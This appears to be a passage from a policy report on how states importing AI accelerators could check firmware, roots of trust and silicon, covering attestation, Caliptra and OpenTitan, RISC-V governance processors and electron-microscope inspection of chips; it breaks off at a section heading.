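For attestation, the laboratory sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator returns a report, signed with a key inside the chip, that contains the number, hashes of the firmware it has loaded, and its security settings. The laboratory checks the vendor's certificate for the key and compares the reported firmware hashes with those of its own build. A match shows that a holder of the key has just signed a statement naming version 7.

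To conclude that version 7 is running, the laboratory must also assume that nobody copied the key, that the chip measured the code it actually runs, and that the report covers everything that matters, including settings as well as code. According to the Linux kernel documentation, software can change some settings on Nvidia's accelerators, including those for the links between chips, without new firmware, so two accelerators with identical firmware may behave differently.

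A public log would help expose the second binary. The vendor would enter the hash of every release in a list that it could add to but not edit, and importers would reject any accelerator that reported a hash missing from the list. Such logs usually hash their entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until a single value remains. Anyone who has that value can confirm that an entry is in a list of a million with only 20 more hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A special build for Malaysia would have to appear in the log, where other customers could see it and ask about it. The log's operator could still show Malaysia one list and everyone else another, so customers would have to compare their final values with each other.

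For accelerator firmware, such logs are less common than the other steps. Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense proposed one for server-management firmware in an abstract for an October 2026 industry summit. Their log would link each firmware package to outside security reviews and to the machine's attestation reports. The CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open-hardware group within the Linux Foundation, published the abstract.

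If every check passes, Malaysia has strong evidence that no reseller or hacker changed the firmware. It has weaker evidence that the vendor didn't tamper with it, because the vendor made the chip that measured the code and installed the key that signed the report.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Secure boot and attestation both depend on the root of trust, so an importer would want to examine that part first. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects have published root-of-trust designs.

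OpenTitan is a design for a complete security chip, with public logic, firmware and documentation. Google developed it with open-source partners over seven years, and the non-profit lowRISC maintains it. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the first version, made by Nuvoton, was on sale in Chromebooks and that Google expected to have it in its data centres later in the year. The project runs more than 40,000 tests every night, and over 275 people have contributed to the code.

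Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested the production chip and earlier engineering samples. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes attempts to disturb the chip with lasers and to extract keys from the physical signals it gives off. The work led to several hardening measures, according to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. The evaluation tested resistance to physical attack, not whether the silicon matches the published design. Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton took part, and lowRISC supplied special test firmware. A sceptical importer might prefer to repeat the tests in its own laboratory, and the project has published its test catalogue so that others can.

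Caliptra is a block that a chipmaker builds into a larger processor. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), written for Microsoft, reports that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022 and that the full design has 1.64 million logic gates. At about four transistors per gate, that is roughly 6.6 million transistors, less than a ten-thousandth of the number in an H100. A team could realistically review all of Caliptra, but that would cover only a tiny part of the accelerator.

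Outsiders may contribute code, attend meetings and use the design for free. Major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote of the four founding companies, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). All four are American, so an importing state can copy the design or suggest changes but has no vote on what goes into the official version.

The Caliptra specification, which the CHIPS Alliance (2024) revised in 2025, places the logic and firmware under an open licence. It leaves out the factory's own design blocks, the analogue circuits, the physical countermeasures, and the testing and setup that follow manufacture. Factories usually supply their cell libraries (ready-made patterns for basic logic gates) under confidentiality agreements, so a chipmaker might not be free to publish its whole layout. Google's announcement does not list the closed parts of the Nuvoton chip, but a commercial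 security chip normally needs similar blocks.

The device's secrets must also stay private. Each Caliptra chip derives its identity key from a random secret it receives during manufacture. The chip can generate this secret itself, or factory equipment can supply it. The CHIPS Alliance specification warns that the equipment might leak the secret or give several chips the same one. Anyone who obtained the secret could then imitate the chip and forge its attestation reports.

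Caliptra lets the owner reduce this risk after delivery by writing another random value into the chip, which combines it with the factory secret to make a second identity key. Someone who copied only the factory secret cannot derive the second key. The owner must register that key without relying on the first identity alone, because the thief could forge that identity and register their own key instead.

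The design also ties a chip's signing keys to its firmware. Before starting a new piece of firmware, the chip calculates roughly

s′ = HMAC(s, h, c)

where s is its current secret, h is the hash of the new firmware, c describes the chip's security state, and HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key. The chip derives its next signing key from s′. Altered firmware has a different h, so it gets a different key and cannot sign as the approved version. This works only if the read-only code that makes the calculation uses the true hash.

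There is less evidence that Caliptra has reached customers than that OpenTitan has. The specification lists commitments from Google and Microsoft for their own cloud chips and from AMD for its server processors. Dark Reading's *Chip giants finalize spec to bake security into silicon* reports that Google is also working with suppliers to put Caliptra into other components, including graphics processors. Axiado, which makes security chips for servers, says it has demonstrated its version with AMD processors. Bryankel claims broad adoption but does not name a product. Nvidia is a founder of Caliptra, but its accelerators do not necessarily contain it. On Hopper and Blackwell, the root of trust is Nvidia's own security processor.

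### What Nvidia has opened

In 2025, when Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, it also wrote that it had "always supported open, transparent software". This is true of some of the software around its accelerators. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), of IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied the H100's confidential-computing system, which encrypts and isolates a customer's work so that the company running the server cannot read it. They found that Nvidia had opened some drivers and its nvTrust attestation tools, while most of the system remained closed. Nvidia has since opened the agent for Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service.

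| Component | Where it runs | Whether the importer can read the source |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel-mode and memory-management drivers | The server's main processor | Yes |
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | The server's main processor | No, Nvidia supplies binaries |
| Firmware for the security and control processors | The accelerator | No |
| nvTrust attestation tools | The customer's server | Yes |
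| Fleet Intelligence agent | The customer's server | Yes, according to Nvidia |
| Remote attestation service | Nvidia's cloud | The customer cannot check what Nvidia's servers run |

The closed firmware runs on three small processors, all of which use the open RISC-V instruction set. To work out what they do, Gu and colleagues added tracing code to the open drivers, intercepted calls to the closed libraries and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They could not determine which processor produces the attestation report. Nvidia engineers said in a talk that one processor does this, but the patents describe a different processor in that role. The researchers note that the discrepancy does not matter to a cloud customer, who has to trust both processors anyway. But an importer that wanted to read the code that produces the report would not know which processor's firmware to request.

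Malaysia could not carry out the first three steps of its check on an Nvidia accelerator because the firmware source is closed. It would have no source to read or rebuild, and would have to compare the reported hashes with Nvidia's own list. The same limit applies to the H20. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* give minimum firmware versions for confidential computing on that chip, along with the attestation software. Attestation could therefore help show a Chinese buyer that an H20 was running firmware approved by Nvidia, but it would not answer the Chinese regulator's question, which was whether something Nvidia had approved contained a backdoor.

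Fleet Intelligence is more open on the customer's side. When Nvidia announced the service, it said it planned to open source the agent. It now says that the source is on GitHub for customers to audit, and that the agent only reads data and cannot change the host's configuration. Nvidia also says customers can write sample output to a local file to see what the agent would send. This partly addresses a cloud provider's worry that the agent might copy its work.

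The rest of the service runs on Nvidia's computers. The accelerator signs its measurements and the agent sends them to Nvidia, where a service compares them with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or a fail. This attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, although the service can also monitor Hopper chips. The service estimates location from the delay between the accelerator and Nvidia's servers, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which relays a Reuters report. A reader of the agent's code can therefore see what leaves the data centre but may not be able to tell how precisely Nvidia can locate the accelerator or how long Nvidia keeps the result.

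A failed check can also have an innocent cause. An Nvidia advisory explains that technicians can permanently disable a faulty memory channel on a Hopper accelerator, which changes the measurements. Older drivers do not recognise the repair and report a mismatch. An importer that saw such a failure would need Nvidia's help to determine whether a repair or an attack had caused it.

### Outside reviews of closed firmware

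A vendor that will not publish its firmware can still let an outsider read it. In 2023, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre equipment, started a programme for this called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), of the security company NCC Group, explain the process in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*.

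The vendor gives an approved reviewer its internal documents and access to its engineers. The two sides agree on the attacks that the product should withstand, and the reviewer then works through up to three scopes:

1. The first looks for flaws that could compromise a single component and can include a reading of the firmware source.
2. The second examines how components interact and which of them rely on one another.
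3. The third covers physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's voltage so that it skips a security check.

The vendor fixes what it can and the reviewer tests again, but the review does not end in a pass or fail. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), a brochure from another reviewer, says that the full report stays confidential and that a shorter, digitally signed one can be published. The vendor decides whether to publish the short report, but can claim the programme's endorsement only if it does. The reviewer may refuse to write the short report if the vendor has withheld too much.

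These rules make the programme useful to an importer, but only within limits. Each endorsement covers one firmware version on one product, so the next release needs another review. A buyer of Nvidia accelerators would have to find a published report for the exact version it runs, and could match that report to an attestation only if the report included the firmware's hash. The vendor also commissions the review. A reviewer looking for accidental flaws may well find a deliberate one, but a government that suspects the vendor would probably want to choose its own reviewer or send its own staff.

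Microsoft commissioned NCC Group to examine an early version of Caliptra in August and September 2023. NCC Group's *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023) covers the read-only startup code and the firmware that loads later. The report and Caliptra's source code are both public, so another team can check the findings or look for what NCC Group missed.

Until recently, S.A.F.E. offered a way to review firmware but did not specify what a secure product should contain. In January 2026 the project added a companion set of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. Government certification is older and narrower. The H100 has a Level 2 validation under FIPS 140-3, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, which helped Nvidia obtain it. An importer that distrusts the US government is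 unlikely to be much reassured by a US government standard, particularly after the Dual_EC affair.

### Where the chain breaks

The first weak point is the code in the chip's read-only memory. Caliptra publishes this code, but an importer cannot install its own build of it. Any copy that the importer reads from the chip passes through circuits made by the same manufacturer. Accidental mistakes in the code are also permanent, since no update can change the memory.

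Even correct startup code can fail under physical attack. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who replace the firmware and then disturb the voltage just as the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Kondziela and colleagues recently tried to bypass secure boot on a client's device by injecting similar faults, and showed in a short time that such attacks were plausible.

A government is more likely to use the signing key, which thieves can also steal. In 2023 a ransomware gang published data stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, including private keys for signing firmware. Some were keys for Intel's Boot Guard, a form of secure boot. Hashes of the matching public keys were permanently set in the hardware, so MSI could not simply replace the keys on computers it had already sold.

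A government may also try to compel the holder of a signing key to use it. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone by writing software that removed the limits on guessing the passcode and signing it so that the phone would accept it. Apple contested the order. The government withdrew after it found another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether it could force a company to sign code. That order was public, but a foreign buyer would have no warning if a vendor received a secret order and complied.

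Later updates weaken the evidence even if nobody does anything wrong, because Malaysia's check of version 7 does not cover version 8. If a mechanism required new firmware every three months, as in the flexHEG example, the laboratory would have to repeat its work four times a year. It would be under the most pressure when an update fixed a serious flaw, because the data centre would stay exposed until the review ended.

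Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the compiler problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984. He described a compiler that added a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he had the compiler recognise its own source as well and insert both tricks into every new copy of itself. He could then delete the tricks from the source, and the corrupted binary would keep producing corrupted compilers from the clean code.

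A reproducible build does not detect this attack. If the vendor and the laboratory both use the corrupted compiler, they get the same backdoored file, and their hashes match.

David A. Wheeler published a countermeasure in 2005 called diverse double-compiling. Let S be the compiler's source, A the suspect binary and T an unrelated compiler. The laboratory compiles S with T to get a compiler, B₁. It then compiles S with B₁ to get B₂, and with A to get A₂. B₁ and an untampered A would contain different machine code, but both would implement S, so they should compile S into identical files. If B₂ and A₂ differ and the build is reproducible, the laboratory has to investigate. If they match, a hidden trick could survive only if T contained it too. This protects firmware well, and an importer could use its own compiler as T. It doesn't cover the tools that turn a hardware design into a layout.

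Attestation depends on trusting the chip itself, and better software cannot change that. Nvidia designed its attestation system to protect a cloud customer from the operator of the server. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues set out, the attacker may control the server's operating system, replace the accelerator's firmware or intercept data on its way to the chip, but the accelerator's security processors are trusted. An importing state that suspects the vendor has to suspect those processors too. The vendor could build a chip that loads one program and signs the hash of another, and the attestation report would still pass every mathematical check.

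### Remedies an importer could ask for

Co-signing protects against a stolen or compelled key. The CHIPS Alliance specification requires both the vendor and the owner to sign Caliptra's firmware. If the importer holds the owner's key, neither the vendor nor a government that controls the vendor can install a secret build without the importer's signature.

The strength of this protection depends on where the chip gets the owner's public key. By default, the chip reads it from the firmware file itself, so a vendor could put a different owner's key in a new file and sign for both parties. The chip would run that firmware, although its attestation report would show the changed key. To prevent this, the chipmaker can include fuses that permanently store a hash of the real owner's key. The chip then will not run firmware without that owner's signature. The specification makes these fuses optional,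 so an importer should require them in the contract and check that they are set on delivery.

OpenTitan goes further by letting ownership transfer give the owner full control of the update schedule, which Google presents as a way to move away from co-signing. This works well for a company protecting its own servers, but it would defeat a chip governance mechanism because the owner could install firmware without the location check. Co-signing is a better compromise for export control because neither side could change the firmware alone.

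An exporter could more easily grant a right to refuse updates. The data centre could then keep running the version that its government has reviewed, but known flaws would remain unpatched. The government has to review an update before it is installed, because the owner may be unable to return to the earlier version. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, which makes a device reject firmware with an older version number.

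Importers could also rely less on vendor-issued identities. Jeff Andersen of Google and Fabrizio Damato of AMD have drafted a standard method for data-centre operators to install their own identity certificates on a device, according to the October 2026 summit abstracts. A state could then keep its own register of chips and notice if one disappeared or an unknown one took its place. The first registration would still depend on the chip's vendor-issued identity.

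Nvidia could offer some of this without publishing its most valuable designs, for example by opening only the firmware that checks location. On its current accelerators, though, closed firmware would start that code and might be able to alter its results. An open root of trust next to the closed firmware, such as a Caliptra block, could report which version of the closed firmware was running. The importer could learn what that version did only from the vendor's own account and from a S.A.F.E. report, if the vendor had commissioned and published one.

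## RISC-V and the wish for technological independence

An importing state that cannot read an accelerator's firmware can ask to design or build the small processor that enforces the rules, or it can stop buying governed chips and use others. RISC-V helps with both, so it could make governance of exported chips more acceptable or help states avoid it.

RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of commands that software may give a processor. Krste Asanović and two students, Andrew Waterman and Yunsup Lee, began work on it in 2010 at the University of California, Berkeley. Most servers use the x86 instruction set, which Intel and AMD control, and most phones use one that the British company Arm licenses for a fee. RISC-V is free to use. Its specification defines the commands but cannot run a program, and RISC-V International, the non-profit association that maintains it, compares it to a dictionary.

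### Open standard, closed chip

An open instruction set, an open processor design, an open layout and a trustworthy finished chip are four different things, though people often treat them as one. Ibex, the small RISC-V core inside OpenTitan, shows how a project can have some of them without the others.

Ibex's instruction set is public, so anyone may write a compiler for it or design a rival core that runs the same programs. Ibex's design code is public too, but only because its developers chose to publish it. RISC-V International tells companies that the source code for their own cores "can be completely closed" and lets them add private instructions, and Nvidia does both.

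To manufacture Ibex, an engineer has to turn its code into a layout using a factory's cell library. Most of these libraries are confidential, but Google and the American chipmaker SkyWater published one in 2020 for a 130-nanometre process, so an open layout is possible on that older technology.

Even a chip made from clean, public code can carry an implant. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) laid out Ibex, an open-source RISC-V core, for a 28-nanometre process, then replaced two cells with cells that had the opposite function. The circuit that decides whether a program may perform a privileged operation then always allowed it, so any program could read secret keys or get round secure boot. The team did not manufacture the altered chip, but the swap needed no new wiring, and one factory employee with access to the files could have made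 the swap without changing the published source.

In 2020, two researchers, Hepp and Sigl, sent a sabotaged RISC-V chip for manufacture. According to *CRESS* (2026), a study that rates hardware attacks, they added four implants to an open-source microcontroller design. One leaks data through the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. They assumed that the attacker had supplied the base design, so they put the implants in the design code itself.

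An importer who sees "RISC-V" on a data sheet learns what software the chip can run, but not who could have tampered with the chip.

### A standard that nobody can withdraw

States want RISC-V mainly because no foreign company or government can take it away. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most advanced server designs to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, because it expected the United States and Britain to refuse the export licences. No seller can withhold the RISC-V specifications in this way, because they are already public under permanent open licences.

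The association has also tried to put itself beyond the reach of American policy. It began in 2015 as a foundation incorporated in the United States, and its foreign members became worried about trade restrictions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. In March 2020 it reincorporated in Switzerland. RISC-V International maintains that the move was not a response to any one country and did not circumvent any existing restriction, though it accepts that members wanted protection from political disruption. *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, instead attributes the move to a wish to avoid breaching US sanctions on Huawei and other Chinese members.

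China has influence over the RISC-V standard but doesn't control it. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* reports that RISC-V's membership grew from 236 in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025, and that its board is split among the United States, China and Europe, with the United States slightly ahead. An importing state can therefore have a say in RISC-V that it doesn't have in Caliptra.

In October 2023, members of Congress began pressing the Biden administration to stop American companies from working on RISC-V with China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. One proposal was to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on the technology. Analysts told The China Project that such limits would be hard to enforce and could stifle innovation. CSET points out that, since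 the move to Switzerland, the Commerce Department cannot restrict the publication of the standard or stop Chinese companies from helping to write it. It could still restrict Americans, but that would mostly reduce American influence over a standard that everyone else would keep using.

The Commerce Department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks. The review does not appear to have produced a rule.

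### How far the national programmes have got

China has gone furthest in promoting RISC-V. In March 2025 EE Times reported that eight government bodies were preparing guidance to promote its use across the country. The aim was to reduce reliance on x86 and Arm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese government shifts focus from x86 and Arm CPUs*, which relays a Reuters report. One of the eight was the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that summoned Nvidia over the H20 four months later. It is unclear whether the eight bodies ever issued the guidance, but in April 2026 China's industry ministry made RISC-V a priority for the 2026–30 five-year plan, according to China Policy's *MIIT pushes RISC-V, AI devices and standardisation as 15th 5-year plan priorities* (2026).

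Chinese firms have announced several RISC-V processors for servers this year, and some of the announcements need careful reading. In March Alibaba presented the XuanTie C950, which it called the fastest RISC-V processor in the world. The Standard's *Alibaba unveils next-gen chip for agentic AI* describes a 5-nanometre chip and notes that Alibaba did not name the factory. Alibaba may not have had a factory to name, because the C950 is a core design for building into chips, according to the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, which expects the chips themselves within a year or two.

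SpacemiT unveiled the V100, a complete processor, in October. It has 46 cores and uses a 12-nanometre process, according to Mendoza (2026) in *Server-class 46-core RISC-V CPU runs mainstream Linux*. Six of the cores come from XiangShan, an open-source Chinese design. SpacemiT claims that the V100 is the first chip to comply fully with the RISC-V server specification, which should let ordinary versions of Linux start on it unmodified. Phoronix, a website that tests Linux hardware, considers it less advanced than current Intel, AMD and Arm server processors.

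The V100 is not a substitute for an Nvidia accelerator either. SpacemiT's AI server has room for eight separate accelerator cards, such as the M100 from the Chinese firm Kunlunxin, and those cards run most of the AI computation. Lanxin, another Chinese company, puts 48 RISC-V cores and dedicated AI circuits on one chip, the LX500. Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers roll out new RISC-V server CPUs for AI demand* (2026) reports that Lanxin was still adapting its software to models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

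The European Union's main effort is DARE, a project to build RISC-V processors, accelerators and software for supercomputers. It started in March 2025 under a partnership that runs to 2030, with €120 million of EU money plus national contributions, according to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates DARE. The first phase covers three chips: a general-purpose processor, an accelerator for scientific computing, and one for running AI models.

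India launched its Digital India RISC-V programme in April 2022. It supports two families of processors, SHAKTI from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and VEGA from C-DAC, a state computing centre, and originally aimed for commercial chips by the end of 2023. The chips produced so far have modest performance. In early 2025 the institute and India's space agency announced that they had booted IRIS, a SHAKTI-based spacecraft controller made by an Indian government laboratory on a 180-nanometre process. C-DAC followed in December 2025 with DHRUV64, which has two cores and runs at 1 gigahertz.

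Processors like these are decades behind an AI accelerator in speed. As governance processors, though, they could be quite useful.

### The governance processor

Nvidia has already shown that small RISC-V cores can manage a large accelerator. It announced in 2016 that it would replace its own Falcon controllers with RISC-V ones. *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), RISC-V International's summary of a talk by Nvidia vice-president Frans Sijstermans, reports that each Nvidia chip has between 10 and 40 of these cores and that the company shipped more than a billion of them in 2024. One group of cores forms the GPU System Processor, which turns high-level requests from the server into detailed commands for the accelerator. It has full access to the accelerator, including the memory.

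Nvidia's own documents support most of this account. *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, part of an Nvidia driver manual, describes a processor that can take over starting and managing the accelerator, with firmware that is on by default. The chapter does not name the instruction set, but according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing*, the H100's system processor and both of its security processors use RISC-V.

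Software on these cores runs in separate partitions. A small program called a separation kernel keeps the partitions from interfering with one another, and engineers can check each one on its own. This would make it more practical to open only the location check, because Nvidia could put it in its own partition and publish the source for that partition and the kernel. An importer would have far less firmware to review, though the startup code would still be closed.

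RISC-V would help an importer in three ways:

- **Writing the code.** Government engineers could write the location check themselves and compile it with their own tools. The instruction set is public, so they would need neither Nvidia's compiler nor its permission to use one.
- **Checking the core.** They could test even a closed core against the public specification. In 2024 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, ran the same random programs on RISC-V processors from different makers and compared the results. They found that faulty instructions on Alibaba's XuanTie C910 let any program write to any part of the memory. This was probably a mistake, but the same method could expose a backdoor if a test happened to trigger it.
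- **Building the processor.** A state could make its own governance processor from an open core, in a factory it trusted, and have it installed next to the accelerator. Each of two rival blocs could supply one, as Aarne and Petrie suggest.

A location check needs very little computing power, because the processor only has to time a reply and sign a short message. DHRUV64's clock ticks once every nanosecond, and light travels 30 centimetres in that time, so the clock would add almost no error to a check that locates a chip to within a few hundred kilometres.

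The full guarantee processor in flexHEG has a harder job, because all the accelerator's data passes through it. An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators. To keep up, a 1-gigahertz core would have to handle 900 bytes per clock cycle, while a 64-bit core usually handles about 8. The governance core could still decide what to allow, but dedicated circuits would have to move and encrypt the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that nobody has yet published how much this would reduce performance. An importer that built the core itself would probably have to buy or license those faster circuits, and would then have to trust them too.

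A larger obstacle is that Malaysia would need Nvidia's consent. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia's accelerators start only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Malaysia could write an excellent location check for Nvidia's RISC-V cores but could not run it unless Nvidia signed it. A separate Malaysian processor would need a place on the circuit board and a connection that the accelerator could not bypass, and only the vendor can provide those. The exporting state would also have to agree, because it would be relying on evidence from a device that the importer had made.

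### Replacing the accelerator

No one needs permission to design a rival accelerator, but the work is much harder. Most of an accelerator's speed comes from matrix-multiplication circuits, fast memory and advanced manufacturing, none of which RISC-V supplies. Asanović writes in RISC-V International's annual report that almost every new AI accelerator project he has seen uses RISC-V. He is a founder of the standard and has an interest in its success. Even if he is right, the RISC-V cores in many of these chips may only direct the circuits that do most of the arithmetic.

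In 2025 the North American company Tenstorrent began selling Blackhole, an accelerator built largely from RISC-V cores. It reads its memory at 512 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100 of 2022. To produce each token (a word or part of one) for a single user, a conventional language model has to read all its weights once. A model with 20 gigabytes of weights could therefore produce at most about 25 tokens a second on Blackhole and about 167 on an H100. These figures show how much speed a buyer would give up on each chip, but they don't compare value for money, because Blackhole is far cheaper and buyers can link several cards together. Nvidia has also released two faster generations since the H100.

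China's closest substitutes rely little on RISC-V. Huawei's Ascend accelerators use the company's own Da Vinci architecture for AI calculations. Alibaba develops its Zhenwu accelerators separately from its XuanTie RISC-V cores, and Elektroniktidningen reports that the best Zhenwu version is said to compete with Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. If China catches up, it will mostly be because its factories, memory and software have improved.

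Software may keep buyers from switching chips for longer than hardware does. Developers have written AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, since 2006. Jiang Yahan, who works in the AI industry in Beijing, told Global Times that customers may refuse to switch if adapting their software costs too much, even when a new chip is technically better.

In 2025 Nvidia announced that it would make CUDA run on servers with RISC-V processors, and it set out the technical requirements at the Hot Chips conference in 2026. ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware, estimates that wide use is perhaps two hardware generations away. A country could then run these servers on Chinese or European RISC-V processors and no longer depend on Intel or Arm, but it would still need Nvidia's accelerators.

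The costs also differ so much that many importing states could afford to build a governance processor but very few could afford a competitive accelerator. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million for a 5-nanometre process, and projects more than $700 million for 3 nanometres and below. The EU's contribution to all of DARE would cover only about a quarter of the lower figure. By contrast, Petrie and Aarne's estimate for a working flexHEG device went no higher than $100 million, and a processor for location checks alone should cost much less.

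### Whether mandates drive buyers away

CSIS makes the commercial case against the Chip Security Act in the same paper. It mainly argues that buyers will come to see American chips as instruments of American law and look for suppliers that seem more neutral. It expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit even if their products are no better. It also expects Beijing to use any tracking requirement as proof that China needs its own chips, as it used earlier export controls to justify investment in the Chinese chipmakers Biren and Moore Threads.

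The H20 dispute is one of its three examples. Another is the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered, partly because the United States controls its embedded software. The third is the Clipper Chip, which gave European and Asian firms a chance to sell alternatives by promising privacy.

Supporters of the Act reply that it covers only data-centre chips and that a location check neither slows a chip nor collects its user's data. If they are right, this addresses buyers' worries about performance and privacy, but not the worry that a later law will add an operating licence.

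India's programme, DARE and the reports of China's draft guidance all came before the Chip Security Act. Governments were already trying to reduce their dependence on foreign processors, and export bans and refused licences had given them enough reason to. A mandate could still speed up these efforts, but nobody has measured by how much.

CSIS's comparisons also assume that buyers have alternatives. A government that rejects the F-35 can buy a French Rafale, and people who disliked Clipper could encrypt their messages with free software. For a Malaysian data centre that rejects Nvidia, the nearest alternatives come mostly from AMD and other American companies under the same export law. Huawei is the main exception, but a buyer that chose it would have to worry about Beijing instead. The Commerce Department also warned in May 2025 that using some of Huawei's Ascend chips might break American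 export rules.

The pull towards substitutes should therefore be weak at first for most importers and grow as the substitutes improve. China is an exception because it already buys inferior chips in order to be independent, and a RISC-V governance processor would be unlikely to change that.

For other importers, RISC-V will be more useful over the next few years in the governance processor, provided that vendors and exporting states allow it. Those vendors and states may have to decide soon. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the more ambitious mechanisms, and another 4 years to deploy them widely. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough for such mechanisms to work for about that long. If an exporting state offered importers a share in the governance processor now, it would do so while they still needed the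 accelerator.

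## Inspecting finished chips

An importing state that won a share in the governance processor, or received a full set of design files, would still have to check whether the delivered silicon matched the design. The label on the package is little help in checking this. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer in Singapore who has designed chips and managed electronics supply chains, once opened some memory cards to find out why a production run had failed. The cards all carried the same brand and capacity, but the chips inside differed widely. Huang (2023) recalls the case in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* to explain why buyers with serious security needs have to look inside.

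### Taking a chip apart

The most thorough method destroys the chip. A technician dissolves or mills away the package to expose the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. In an advanced chip, the transistors lie under a dozen or more layers of metal wiring. A scanning electron microscope can show details a few nanometres across, but only on the surface. The technician therefore photographs the top layer, removes it by polishing or etching, photographs the next one, and continues down to the transistors. Software joins the pictures of each layer and compares them with the layout.

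An inspector who mainly wants to check the logic gates can remove silicon from the back of the chip until the lowest layer shows. That leaves far less to photograph, but the inspector doesn't see most of the wiring.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well inspecting chips from the back works. The test chips, which Thorben Moos had designed for his doctorate, were made in four manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The study assumed an honest designer and a dishonest factory or courier.

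The researchers could not add implants to finished chips, so a red team altered the layout files instead. Replacing a logic cell in the file with filler, which occupies unused space, made the real chip appear to contain an extra cell, and relabelling one type of gate as another made it appear to contain a substitute. The red team made ten such changes at random positions for each of four chips, a total of 40 among 3.4 million cells. The blue team then had to find them without knowing what to look for or where, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*.

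The blue team milled and etched each chip from the back and photographed it with an electron microscope. The image of the 65-nanometre chip combined 4,225 pictures. Joining the pictures distorted the image slightly, so the team corrected the perspective before laying it over the layout and cropping out each cell. The team's software looked for added cells by searching the supposed filler for vias, the small metal connections between layers, which logic cells contain. It looked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of the type named in the layout.

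| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
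| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by debris or dust. The oldest chip produced far more false alarms than the 65-nanometre one, so small features were not the only cause. The team thinks a clean room, a microscope built for photographing chips and better software would improve the results.

All three misses were among the six replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Six is too few to estimate how often the method would miss replaced cells on that chip, since detecting three of six is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. The red team also chose positions at random, whereas a real attacker could choose cells that look alike. Some alterations can't be seen under a microscope at all.

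An AI accelerator is much harder to inspect. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, about 850 times the area that the blue team examined at 28 nanometres. At the same speed, one microscope would take three and a half years to image it. The H100 is also made on a 4-nanometre-class process, whose logic cells are roughly a quarter as tall as those at 28 nanometres. If the images had to be four times finer in each direction, they would need 16 times as many pixels, and imaging would take about 55 years.

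A hundred microscopes could finish in about seven months, and faster models would help. But even if false alarms grew only in proportion to the area, someone would have to resolve about 300,000 of them for a single chip. Nvidia's newer accelerators join two dies of roughly this size.

### Looking through the silicon

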